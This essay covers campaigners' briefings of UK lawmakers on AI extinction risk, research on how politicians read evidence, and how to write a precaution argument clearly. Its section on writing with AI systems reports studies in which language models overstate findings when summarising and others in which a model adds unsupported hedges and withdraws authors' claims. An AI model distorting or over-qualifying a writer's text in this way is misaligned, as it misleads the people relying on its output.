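Most lawmakers never attend a hearing on AI, so campaigners brief them in their offices. The most detailed account of these briefings comes from Leticia García Martínez of the campaign group ControlAI, who briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025. She was reporting on her own organisation's work, with no comparison group or independent observer.

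García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, judged that 80 to 85 per cent of these lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems.

García Martínez found that when she opened with "AI poses an extinction risk", people asked how before she had explained anything that would help them follow the answer. So she opened instead with the 2023 statement on extinction and handed over the list of signatories. Parliamentarians would scan the page and remark on the names. Expert opinion did badly in AI Impacts' poll of the public, perhaps because the poll gave readers a low number, while García Martínez showed famous names and no number.

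She advises against terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems", and against dense detail. Parliamentarians who back a campaign have to explain why to constituents and colleagues, and they will avoid the subject if they can't remember the argument. Her examples of memorable lines include "AI is grown, not built", an image Bourgon also used.

Her main argument is that AI should have to meet strict safety standards because other high-risk sectors do and AI is comparable to them. She writes that an opponent must either call the existing standards excessive or deny that AI is comparable.

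The argument isn't valid as written, because its second premise describes rules that bridges, drugs and aircraft do face, while its conclusion is about rules that AI should face. The argument needs a third premise, that those rules are justified and that similar risks deserve similar rules. Most listeners will assume this without noticing, and few will object to it. The first premise is the one that needs defending, since "comparable to other high-risk sectors" covers most of what Carlsmith argued in six steps.

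Russell used the same comparison in 2023, adding that food safety experts had assured him there were far more rules for sandwiches than for AI. He also acknowledged the comparison's limits. Engineers can test a bridge by loading it to several times its expected weight, but Russell wrote that nobody knows how to write a criterion that excludes only the AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. If companies must pass a test that doesn't exist, the demand for ordinary safety standards becomes a ban. Russell accepts that consequence ("so be it"), but a parliamentarian who agreed to treat AI like aircraft may not have realised she was agreeing to a ban.

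García Martínez also reports objections, which reveal more about what lawmakers understand than polite agreement does. One parliamentarian said that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests asking in reply whether boards always work perfectly. Most people will admit that they don't, but that doesn't settle much. If boards stop nine dangerous projects in ten, they remove most of the danger from any one project, but with ten independent projects, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 per cent. The parliamentarian had identified a real premise of the argument, and it would be useful to ask how often boards fail and how many companies are trying.

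### What a signature shows

One in three of the lawmakers she had met by May 2025 publicly supported the campaign. Staffers and MPs had told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

The campaign then grew quickly. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings and more than 100 supporters by February 2026. According to lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the campaign had 125 supporters three months later, and about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who hadn't already supported it signed after a meeting. The post comes from members of an allied group, who declare the conflict of interest. They compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and find that it recruited unusually fast.

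García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that lawmakers understand the issue and care about it. A stance is good evidence that they are willing to be associated with the issue, but politicians can sign for reasons other than understanding or concern. She says recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters because MPs saw trusted colleagues involved and heard from more constituents, neither of which would have taught them anything about alignment.

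Signing the statement also commits an MP to less than it seems to, and even one who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign it honestly. The statement begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority, which is true whether or not they are right. The campaign itself claims only that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems.

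In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs went further than signing and proposed giving ministers the power to shut down AI systems and data centres in an emergency. They have to defend that proposal to opponents, so their speeches in those debates would be better evidence that they understand the arguments than their signatures.

ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members and staff of the US Congress since mid-2025. According to lgonza's post, it has briefed 18 members, and staff from more than 90 offices. Neither source reports what share of those briefed were supportive or what they found confusing.

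According to the same post, British ministers had at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI.

### How politicians read evidence

Research on other subjects suggests that clear briefings may not be enough. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and four colleagues ran survey experiments that asked 954 Danish politicians to judge from simple figures which of two service providers had done better. When one provider was public and the other private, politicians tended to misread figures that went against their views on privatisation. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. When given more evidence, the politicians relied on their existing attitudes even more, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

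Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan found in *Motivated reasoning and policy information* that politicians relied more on their attitudes and less on the information when asked to justify their judgements. They were also harder to correct than the public. Perhaps politicians are so used to defending positions that they hear a request for reasons as a request for a defence.

For *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. They found that ideology also distorted how these unelected officials read data, although their job was to be impartial. Discussing the problem with others seemed to reduce some biases.

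Evidence does change some decisions. In an experiment reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the share of municipalities that sent such letters by 10 percentage points. The mayors had little reason to resist, because the letters were cheap and uncontroversial. Lawmakers have more reason to resist a ban on superintelligence, which would be expensive and controversial.

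None of these experiments was about AI. People engage in motivated reasoning to defend attitudes they already hold, but many of the parliamentarians García Martínez met had never thought about superintelligence. She found that a lawmaker's background mattered more than their party, and that having a child who worked in technology could make a difference.

That may not last. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, and Liu reports that senators at the same hearing split over whether slowing down would give China the lead. A senator who has taken a public position on that question has a reason to judge the next risk estimate too high or too low, whether it is presented as an equation or a story.

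## How should a decision-theoretic claim be written for these readers?

Clear writing can make sure that politicians know what a claim means and which part of it they are rejecting, though it won't stop them from interpreting evidence in favour of positions they already hold. Experiments on equations, examples and probabilities suggest presenting a claim in this order: the conclusion, its assumptions, one worked case, the rule in words and finally the formula.

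### From the conclusion to the formula

The table grades the support for each step. Direct support means researchers tested the practice itself on readers without special training and found that it helped them understand. Indirect support comes from a different task, such as algebra problems. Judgement means the step rests on cases and reasoning.

| Step | Reason for it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| State the conclusion and its main condition in one sentence | Senator Blumenthal kept Russell's conclusion but changed the reason for it | Judgement |
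| Name the assumptions that the conclusion needs | In *Collins* and at Clark's trial, the error lay in an assumption that nobody defended | Judgement |
| Work through one case with small whole numbers | Students solved simple stories more often than equations, and counts helped people interpret a screening test | Indirect |
| State the general rule in words | Readers can follow an example and still not apply its rule elsewhere | Indirect |
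| Give the formula last, define every symbol and say that readers may skip it | Logic students did better with text and a formula than with either alone | Indirect |

None of the five habits has direct support, but the narrower habit of printing the number beside a word like "unlikely" does. In 24 countries, it brought readers' interpretations of such words closer to what climate scientists meant.

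The main text should state only the assumptions that could reverse the conclusion. To find them, a writer can swap each assumption for a plausible alternative and check whether the conclusion still holds. The rest can go in a note, because the off-switch game needs at least six assumptions and few legislators will weigh that many.

Official guidance recommends much of this. A 2017 guide written for Defra, Britain's environment department, recommends explaining the logic of an argument early, making assumptions transparent and not over-claiming. It also warns about specialist words that have a different everyday meaning, such as "power" in the power-seeking theorems. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge project on communicating evidence, listed this guide in its *Resources for civil servants and government officials*, alongside the Home Office's 2020 toolkit on uncertainty and the centre's own 2021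 checklist. The centre closed at the end of 2022, but its guides are still online.

The centre's best-known advice is a set of five rules, which Kerr and colleagues tested in messages about vaccines and nuclear power. Writers should aim to inform rather than persuade, give a balanced account without false balance, disclose uncertainty, say how good the evidence is, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

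The Winton Centre observes that most of these guides deal with risks where people broadly agree about what could happen and how likely it is. They barely cover cases where experts disagree or won't give a number, such as AI catastrophe. A writer on AI risk therefore also has to explain how far apart the experts are and why.

A Winton Centre leaflet on policy evidence adds that policymakers want to see a proposal's financial costs and negative consequences. People who write about extinction can easily leave these out because they look small by comparison.

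### Three versions of one page

Suppose a legislator has to vote on a $50 billion programme to test advanced AI systems. The other figures are the invented ones that illustrated the rule for precautions, a $20 trillion disaster with a 2 per cent chance of happening, which the programme would halve. A researcher might write:

> Let D be the disaster, a the programme, L the loss and C the cost. A risk-neutral planner prefers a if and only if [P(D | not a) − P(D | a)] × L > C. With P(D | not a) = 0.02, P(D | a) = 0.01, L = $2 × 10^13 and C = $5 × 10^10, the left-hand side is $2 × 10^11, so the planner prefers a.

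This is correct, and a budget analyst could check it in a minute. Most lawyers would stop reading at the first bracket. Even someone who reads to the end may not notice that the argument depends on P(D | a) = 0.01, which looks no more doubtful than the other numbers. Hardly anyone outside economics will recognise that "risk-neutral" is also an assumption.

A press officer might write:

> There is a 2 per cent chance that AI will cause a $20 trillion disaster. We can cut that risk in half for $50 billion, so every dollar we spend will save four. This is insurance, which every sensible family has.

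Anyone can read this, and the numbers match the researcher's. But "can" presents an estimate as a fact, and "will save four" presents an average as a guaranteed result. "In half" makes a reduction of one percentage point sound larger than it is. The comparison to insurance is also wrong, because insurance doesn't prevent losses.

Readers may not trust a writer less for giving only a relative figure. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 763 people chose which of four vaccine messages they found most trustworthy. Twenty-nine per cent chose the message that gave only the relative benefit, the equivalent of saying a risk is cut "in half", and 28 per cent chose one that gave both the benefit and the harms in absolute terms.

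A version that follows the five steps might read:

> Spending $50 billion on testing advanced AI systems is worthwhile if the testing makes a major disaster less likely by at least 3 chances in 1,000. Our advisers think it would, but nobody has measured this. Critics say that companies will learn to build dangerous systems that pass the tests, in which case the testing may achieve almost nothing. Our conclusion also assumes that saving money on average is a good enough reason to spend it. Someone who prefers a certain benefit, such as a new hospital, can accept every figure below and still vote no. Out of 1,000 possible futures, our advisers expect an AI disaster costing about $20 trillion in roughly 20 without the testing and roughly 10 with it. Preventing those 10 disasters is worth $200 billion on average across the 1,000 futures, four times the cost of the testing. In the other 990 futures,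 the country spends the money and the testing changes nothing. These figures are judgements, not counts of past disasters, and our advisers' estimates of how many disasters the testing would prevent range from 0 to 15. It is still worth the money if it prevents 3, but not if it prevents 2. The same reasoning works for any precaution, and staff who want to try other figures can use the
> formula d × L > C, where d is the fall in the probability of a disaster (here 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01), L is the loss if it happens ($20 trillion) and C is the cost of the precaution ($50 billion). When d × L is greater than C, the precaution saves more than it costs on average.

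The first sentence now includes the condition that the researcher buried in a bracket and the press officer dropped. A count out of 1,000 replaces "in half", so the reader can see that 10 futures change and 990 don't. A legislator who disagrees can see what to dispute, either how well testing works or whether averages should decide the matter. The comparison with insurance is gone because the case is simple enough without one.

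This version is also several times as long as the press officer's, so some readers won't finish it. A page about extinction would also have to say whether the loss includes future generations.

### When to keep the symbols

The testing programme calculation was easy to explain in words because each quantity appears in it only once. When a quantity appears twice, as in the calculation of the off-switch game's threshold of about 95 per cent, the writer can state the answer in words but should print the equation in a note.

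Symbols also help when a claim combines "for all" with "there is". Suppose one dangerous AI system steals passwords, another lies to its users and a third copies itself. Each has its own test, which catches only that system. Then for every dangerous system there is a test that catches it, but there is no test that catches every dangerous system. A law that makes companies pass one standard test would be safe only if that test caught every dangerous system.

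"A test will catch every dangerous system" could mean that each dangerous system will fail at least one test, or that a single test will catch them all. In logical notation, the first claim begins ∀s ∃t and the second ∃t ∀s, where ∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there is", s is a system and t is a test. To write out the symbols, the author has to decide which claim the evidence supports. The author can then give a legislator the claim in English: "Each of these systems fails some test, but no single test catches them all." This advice is a judgement based on how the two sentences work, not on an experiment with readers.

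Staff who have to check the calculation need the formula as well. An aide who thinks the disaster would cost $5 trillion can use that figure for L in d × L and find that the saving now equals the $50 billion cost. A spreadsheet with the same three quantities should work just as well for someone who dislikes algebra.

### Testing a draft

A readability formula can't show whether anyone will understand a page, because it mostly measures the lengths of words and sentences. A sentence with its words in reverse order therefore gets the same score as the original, as *Performance-based readability testing of participant information for a Phase 3 IVF trial* (Knapp, Raynor and colleagues, 2009) points out.

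A better method is the one European law requires for patient leaflets. Drug companies must test each leaflet on members of the public, who have to find particular facts in it and explain them. Writers revise the leaflet after each group of 10 readers. The final version must be tested on two groups, and at least 8 in 10 readers must find and understand each fact.

Knapp and colleagues applied this to a seven-page information sheet for women considering a trial of fertility treatment. Twenty women read the original sheet and another 20 read a rewritten one, and each answered 21 questions. Out of 420 answers in each group, 30 showed a lack of understanding with the original and 17 with the rewritten one. Two women answered every question correctly with the original, and 10 did with the rewritten one. The biggest gain was on a question about a hormone, which 9 women understood from the original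 and all 20 understood from the rewritten one. But the number of answers that women couldn't find rose from 1 to 5, so the rewriting also caused problems that only another test would reveal.

Requiring two groups is sensible. If only 60 per cent of readers would understand a sentence, a single group of 10 will still reach the 8-in-10 standard about one time in six, but two groups in a row will do so only about one time in 36. Pelizzari (2024), in *The Challenges for EU User Testing Policies for Patient Information Leaflets*, criticises companies for testing their own leaflets and for using samples that lack variety. A campaign group that tests its briefing on its own volunteers makes both mistakes.

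A writer talking with one reader can use teach-back, a method doctors and nurses use with patients. The patient explains the information in their own words, the clinician re-explains anything the patient got wrong, and the patient tries again. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends opening with a remark that puts the burden on the explainer. With a legislator's aide, the writer might say, "I'm not sure this page is clear. How would you explain it to your boss?" The question is realistic because the aide will have to give that explanation.

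The evidence that teach-back improves knowledge is mixed. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine trials with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit was that parents measured medicine more accurately. The evidence for gains in knowledge was weaker, and teach-back was often combined with other help, such as simpler leaflets or a standard syringe. Another review, *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, found that knowledge was among the outcomes that improved most consistently. Even if teach-back teaches readers nothing, a writer can use it to find the sentences in a draft that they don't understand.

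Teach-back works less well online. Google researchers asked paid survey participants to write out what they had understood, but many answers were too short to use, so the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions (Guidroz, Ardila et al., 2025, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*).

Good questions ask readers to work something out, since copying a sentence from the page shows only that they found it. For the page on AI testing, three would be enough:

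- If the testing prevented 1 disaster in 1,000 futures, would it be worth its cost? (No. It would save $20 billion on average.)
- If the testing works as the advisers expect, in how many of the 1,000 futures does it make a difference? (10.)
- A new study finds that the danger is twice as great as the advisers thought, but that the testing would do nothing to reduce it. Is the case for the testing now stronger or weaker? (Much weaker.)

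The third question checks whether the reader noticed the key assumption. Someone who remembers only that AI is dangerous and that testing takes few resources will say "stronger". A guess would be right half the time, so readers should also give a reason.

Some people who haven't seen the page should also be asked the same questions. In *Informing Potential Participants about Research*, Kirkby, Calvert and colleagues (2013) quizzed people they had invited to join a blood pressure study. Those who had opened none of the electronic information averaged 11 out of 15, the same as those who had received it. They had apparently answered from general knowledge, and a quiz that people can pass that way can't show that a text taught them anything.

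### Writing with an AI system

Many writers will ask an AI system to produce the plain version, and this can help. Guidroz and colleagues randomly assigned 4,563 people to read difficult texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini, or both. Among people who could look back at the text, those with the original answered 44.3 per cent of questions correctly, and those with the simplified version answered 48.2 per cent correctly. The gain was much larger for biomedical articles (14.6 percentage points) than for legal texts (3.5). Readers of the simplified texts were more confident in their answers but still got more than half of them wrong.

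A simplified text can also claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by 10 models. They looked for three changes: dropping a limit such as "most" or "in this group", moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. On 100 medical articles, the odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by expert writers. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds. Summaries by Claude models did not differ clearly from the originals.

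These changes turn a theorem about most reward functions into "AI seeks power", and they may already be affecting how researchers write. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 per cent less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived, while words such as "prove" and "show" stayed about as common as before. The timing is consistent with language models removing cautious wording, but other changes in the field could have contributed.

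The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from March 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones hedge too much instead. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs about results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra added 1.3 qualifications per 100 words that the source did not support, compared with 0.04 in the authors' own text. It also withdrew about 8 per cent of the authors' claims. Two PhD students checked a sample against the full papers and found that most of the withdrawals corrected an overstatement, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. In a small study, readers found such rewrites harder to read.

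The instruction made a large difference. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, the models added almost no unsupported qualifications. A writer could therefore ask a model for a list of overstated claims, decide which objections are right, and then ask separately for polishing. Otherwise, the model may surround the one condition that matters, whether the testing works, with a dozen unimportant ones.

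It also helps to check sources one at a time. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave 22 models questions from newly accepted papers, along with abstracts of related work. The models overstated how closely the papers they cited addressed each question, but recognised most of these errors when they checked the papers individually. The more capable models judged better, but had a larger gap between what they could recognise and what they wrote.

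Google's researchers used a check that a person can do by hand on a single page. It splits the original into separate claims, looks for each one in the new version, and lists anything the new version added. Applied to the press officer's paragraph, it would flag the promise to save four dollars and the missing assumption about averages. The researchers' scoring treated an invented fact as twice as serious as a lost nuance. For a decision-theoretic claim, losing a condition can be as bad as inventing a fact, because the condition may be the only thing a legislator needs to dispute.

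### If readers stop at the top

Kirkby and colleagues' results suggest that if a page puts the formula last, many readers who need that detail won't reach it. They gave 44 people an electronic information sheet with up to three levels of detail and recorded every click. Eighteen opened nothing, another 18 opened only the shortest level, and 8 went further. The median reading time was 57 seconds. These people were deciding whether to hear more about a low-risk study, so a legislator facing a $50 billion vote might take longer, though legislators also have more to read.

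Layering a document may make it feel clearer without helping people learn more from it. In *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development*, Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues (2013) gave health professionals in Kenya either full research reviews or the same reviews preceded by a short summary and a narrative report. The professionals rated the layered version as clearer, but answered 62 per cent of questions correctly with it, compared with 70 per cent with the full review alone. This difference could be due to chance.

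Other trials have had better results. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* (Sharp, Baki and colleagues, 2022) found five trials of new summary formats, three of which reported better understanding. It also collected 126 recommendations for writing summaries, 116 of them based only on interviews and focus groups.

If most people read only the opening, it has to be accurate by itself. Someone who reads just the first two sentences of the page on AI testing still learns that the case depends on how well the testing works, and that nobody has measured this. Kirkby and colleagues suggest that information sheets could concentrate on what readers wouldn't expect, since they guess the rest correctly. People normally expect a safety programme to make them safer, so the opening should say that this one might not.

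### If counterarguments lower concern

Campaigners have some reason to leave out counterarguments. Estimates of the risk tended to fall when AI Impacts included them, and Kerr and colleagues' one-sided text won more support for nuclear power than their balanced one. But for vaccines, what people intended to do didn't differ between the two texts. Kerr and colleagues didn't ask people what they would have decided before reading, so they can't tell whether the one-sided text raised support or the balanced one lowered it.

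A fall in support is sometimes the right result. If companies really can build dangerous systems that pass the tests, a legislator should be less keen to pay for testing. If the writer leaves out this objection, opponents will still raise it in the debate, when she will have no answer ready and good reason to feel misled.

Balanced texts may also help with doubtful readers, who are the hardest to reach. These readers trusted the balanced texts more and reported arguing with them less in their heads. However, the balanced vaccine text was longer, at 542 words compared with 289 for the other.

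However, Kerr and colleagues tested text that took no side, while the page on AI testing reports what the advisers believe and leans towards spending the money. They mention text that gives all the evidence and also openly makes a recommendation, but leave it for future research. A writer who wants to stay within what they tested can cut "Our advisers think it would" from the opening and let the legislator decide.
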